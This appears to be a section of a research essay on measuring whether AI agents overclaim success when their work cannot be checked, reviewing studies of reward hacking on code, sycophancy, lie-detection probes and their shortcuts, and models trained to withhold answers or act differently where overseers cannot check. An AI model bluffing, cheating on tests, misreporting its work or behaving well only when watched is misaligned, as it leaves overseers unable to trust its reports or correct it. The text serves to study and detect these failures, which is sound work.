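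An answer published later shows whether an agent's conclusion was right, but not whether the agent overclaimed. An agent can be wrong after careful work, or right after ignoring a result that cast doubt on its conclusion. Researchers therefore have to compare the agent's report with its records as well as with that answer. They can also check its stated confidence across many conclusions. If an agent says it is 90% sure of each of 100 conclusions and only 70 are right, it is overconfident, even though no single error proves it.

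The questions that get answered are also not a random sample, since those that people settle within a year or two are probably easier to settle than the rest. Some published answers are wrong, too.

Researchers can test an extrapolation without waiting if experts already know the answer, as in sandwiching. Such tasks can also help separate two explanations of overclaiming. If training rewarded the agent for looking successful, its false claims should cluster in the parts of the work its overseer can't judge. If the agent simply lacks ability, false claims should be about as common in equally difficult parts that the overseer understands.

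Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with an agent's help, looks for them. This would show which errors escape review, but not how often agents make them without being told to.

### Changing only the check

Coding and research differ in more than checkability, so a better comparison gives the agent the same tasks twice. The researchers tell the agent in one version that a reviewer will rerun its experiments, and in the other that nobody can rerun them. They keep the correct answers for both versions so that they can score the agent's work.

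Bottman and Oblomkov did something close to this in training. They trained copies of a model on the same task with two kinds of reward. One was given for an honest attempt only if a checker accepted it. The other was given for honest attempts at random, at the rate at which the starting model's attempts succeeded, so the two rewards were equal on average at the start. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checked runs ended honest and none of the randomly rewarded runs did.

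So removing a check can produce bluffing even when the task and the initial reward stay the same. But the check seems to have worked mainly by making the model better at the honest task. In one set of logic-puzzle runs, the share of valid attempts rose from 77% to about 86% under the checker, while the lottery did not reward improvement. These results concern how the absence of a check shapes a model during training. The two-version test would directly address how a finished agent behaves when it notices that nobody can check its work.

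### Repairing the failure in one place

If one mechanism causes both failures, repairing it in coding should also reduce overclaiming in research. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried a similar experiment with code and sycophancy (here, dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees). They trained a detector to recognise one kind of reward hacking, then used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training a model on another kind of task.

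| Detector used during training | Sycophancy | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.3% |
| Trained on code | 54.8% | 19.6% |
| Trained on sycophancy | 38.4% | 48.2% |

The code detector achieved about half the reduction in sycophancy that the sycophancy detector did, which looks like a partly shared mechanism. However, detectors were poor at recognising reward hacking when they moved between code and the other tasks. Their AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random bad answer a more suspicious score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

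Sycophancy also fell under interventions unrelated to code. On one model, an ordinary penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered it from 71.8% to 57.6%. On another, a detector trained on randomly chosen examples, with an AUROC of just 0.58, lowered it from 67.6% to 49.2%. Much of the benefit could therefore come from weakening the reward in general. A fairer test would compare the code detector with a scrambled one that reduces rewards by the same amount.

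Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, reduced cheating by Qwen3.5-27B without retraining it. They found directions in the model's internal activity that distinguished planning to cheat on code from declining to cheat, then adjusted the activity along those directions as the model worked. Their best interventions reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks from 27% to 3% or less. Directions found in coding also reduced cheating on written tasks that involved no code.

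One of the directions also affected fiction. When the model wrote stories in which a character had something to lose by being honest, pushing it towards cheating made the characters lie more often, and pushing it away made them lie somewhat less. The direction therefore seems to involve more than cheating on tests, although a character's lie is not a false report by the model. The study used only one model, and Meek and colleagues needed 91 examples of the written tasks to decide how strongly to intervene, which nobody could label for an uncheckable task.

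A repair can also replace one error with another. When Bottman and Oblomkov heavily rewarded honest bug reports, with pr/b at 3, their two code models began reporting more bugs that weren't there. The share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. A laboratory that counts only false claims of success could mistake a similar change for greater honesty.

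### Looking inside the model

A probe trained on one kind of falsehood should also detect another if the two have the same internal cause. Researchers have used this test more often than any of the other designs, with mixed results.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report some of the most encouraging results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of these, the text itself showed whether the model had said something false, for instance by misreporting what a tool had returned. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that the text can't reveal. Eight models had learned in training to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and honest from another. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.63 for the worst.

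This resembles moving from checkable to uncheckable statements, except that the researchers knew which goal each model had. The probes were also not clearly better than asking the models whether they had answered truthfully. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked this and measured how strongly the models leaned towards admitting a lie, the median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

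A probe can't detect a lie if the model doesn't believe it is lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models had learned to promote a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers. For users on a free plan, the probe flagged only 2%, no more than its false-alarm rate, so an auditor who tested only free accounts would have missed the hidden goal. The researchers suggest that the model may play a different character with free users, one that "believes" it has no such goal.

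Probes can also learn something other than dishonesty. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But the lies followed a common template, which the probe may have learned to recognise, so the result doesn't settle whether the probe detected dishonesty.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in eight earlier probes. In one test, a model must answer in square brackets and the question is 7 + 6. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. All but one of the probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to recognise obedience. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

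A new probe was trained partly on examples where the truth conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests, as its makers had designed it to. Other shortcuts probably remain. On one model, an earlier probe also passed the three tests but scored only 0.17 when the model played a character with false beliefs.

Researchers disagree about what these probes detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that they detect an intention to deceive, not patterns specific to a subject. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game.

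Whether a probe generalizes may depend more on the kind of lie than on its subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Overclaiming is arguably closer to sycophancy than to a false statement about geography, so a probe's success with simple facts is weak evidence that it would detect overclaiming.

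When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of falsehood together, it worked on all of them. So a general signal exists, but they needed labelled examples of sycophantic lies to find it. That signal may not cause honesty. Intervening along it made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while intervening along most of the narrower signals made it slightly better. A probe could therefore work on both checkable and uncheckable tasks without having found a shared mechanism.

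Even a probe that keeps working may need its cutoff adjusted. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff. It still ranked true and false cases well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But all its scores for the false cases had shifted, and it classed 55% to 98% of them as true at the original cutoff. Researchers would need an answer key to know where to put the new one. Meek and colleagues caution against using such measurements as a training target, because capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity.

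### Two hundred research questions

A full design might combine a recorded prediction with withheld answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory collects 200 research questions whose results it knows but the agent doesn't, and rates four fifths as hard. Reweighting the agent's record on easy and hard coding tasks gives the earlier prediction of 16.4% overclaiming, or about 33 cases. A rival theory, that the agent's overclaiming is mostly a habit tied to software tests, predicts 5%, or 10 cases.

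If the agent overclaims on k questions, the likelihood ratio in favour of the 16.4% prediction is:

L = (0.164 / 0.05)ᵏ × (0.836 / 0.95)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

| Overclaims found | Observed rate | Plausible true rates (95% interval) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% | 1.1 million to 1 for the 16.4% prediction |
| 20 | 10% | 7% to 15% | 2.1 to 1 for the 16.4% prediction |
| 8 | 4% | 2% to 8% | 3.4 million to 1 for the 5% prediction |

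The extreme ratios assume that every question provides independent evidence. If the questions come from 20 projects, ten from each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 71 independent questions. The ratio for 30 cases then falls to roughly 140 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

Thirty cases would support applying the rate found in coding, but they wouldn't show that the cause is the same. An agent that often misunderstood statistics could produce the same total. To find out, the researchers would need to check how many of the 30 reports left out an unfavourable result that the agent had recorded, as its coding reports did.

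Twenty cases would fit neither prediction. If the true rate were 16.4%, the chance of finding 20 or fewer would be 0.7%, and if it were 5%, the chance of finding 20 or more would be 0.3%. Wrong difficulty ratings could explain the result, since the coding record predicts exactly 20 cases if only 44% of the questions are hard. But re-rating the questions after seeing the result would make almost any count fit, so the laboratory has to finalize the ratings beforehand.

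Finding eight cases would count heavily against the transported rate if the graders notice most overclaims. But if 33 reports contained overclaims and the graders missed three quarters of them, they would also find about eight. If they missed two fifths, they would find about 20. The laboratory can estimate the fraction they miss by planting reports with known false claims among the ones they read.

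It also has to specify the denominator of the failure rate. *Countdown-Code* measures cheating only among programs that pass the visible tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise seem perfectly honest. Similarly, if the agent admits that it has no answer to 80 of the 200 questions and overclaims on 20 of the other 120, its overclaim rate is 10% of all the questions but 17% of those it claims to have answered.

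A count well above 33 would also refute the prediction, and would be more worrying. If the lack of a check raised the rate to 34%, as in the earlier example, the laboratory should expect about 68 cases.

If a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of independent trials. After 100 clean trials, that limit is about 3%, and an agent that overclaimed at that rate would produce 300 false reports in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

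### The step to tasks nobody can check

All these tests depend on tasks that someone can eventually check. Researchers withhold a result, consult an expert or give a model a goal they already know. Applying the findings to a task that nobody will ever be able to check requires a further inference, which no count of failures can test directly.

A trend across checkable tasks could support extrapolating to uncheckable ones. Researchers could give an agent similar tasks and vary whether someone will check the answer immediately, within a day, after a month or after a year. If the agent overclaims on about 16% of tasks at every delay, they could reasonably expect a similar rate when no one will ever check. If the rate rises from 6% to 10%, 15% and 21% as the delay grows, they should expect an even higher one. But the trend may not extend to uncheckable tasks, because an agent might treat every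 eventual check alike and behave differently only when there is none.

A mechanism that doesn't depend on the check would better support an extrapolation. Suppose an agent overclaims because it loses track of unfavourable results in long records. The failure would then depend on the length of the records, whether or not anyone will check the conclusion. Researchers could also see part of this mechanism in the agent's records of the uncheckable task.

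Bowkis and colleagues describe two broader approaches: understanding how training generalizes, in enough detail to predict performance on a task without evaluating it, and improving oversight until people can judge the task, perhaps by dividing it into easier parts. Better oversight would reduce how far we have to extrapolate, but some of the parts would still require judgement.

The extrapolation fails if a model detects when someone can check its work, because it could then behave well at every graded level and differently beyond them. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that this is possible by training conditional policies into small models. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) likewise trained a model to withhold answers selectively where its overseer would be unlikely to find them.

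Researchers can make such a split harder to sustain by mixing questions whose answers they withhold with similar questions that have no known answer. If the agent can't tell them apart, its behaviour on the answered questions is a fair guide to its behaviour on the others. This could work for ordinary research questions, but it is unlikely to work for a question such as whether a powerful new system would do serious harm if it had the chance, because the agent can tell from the question that nobody has the answer.
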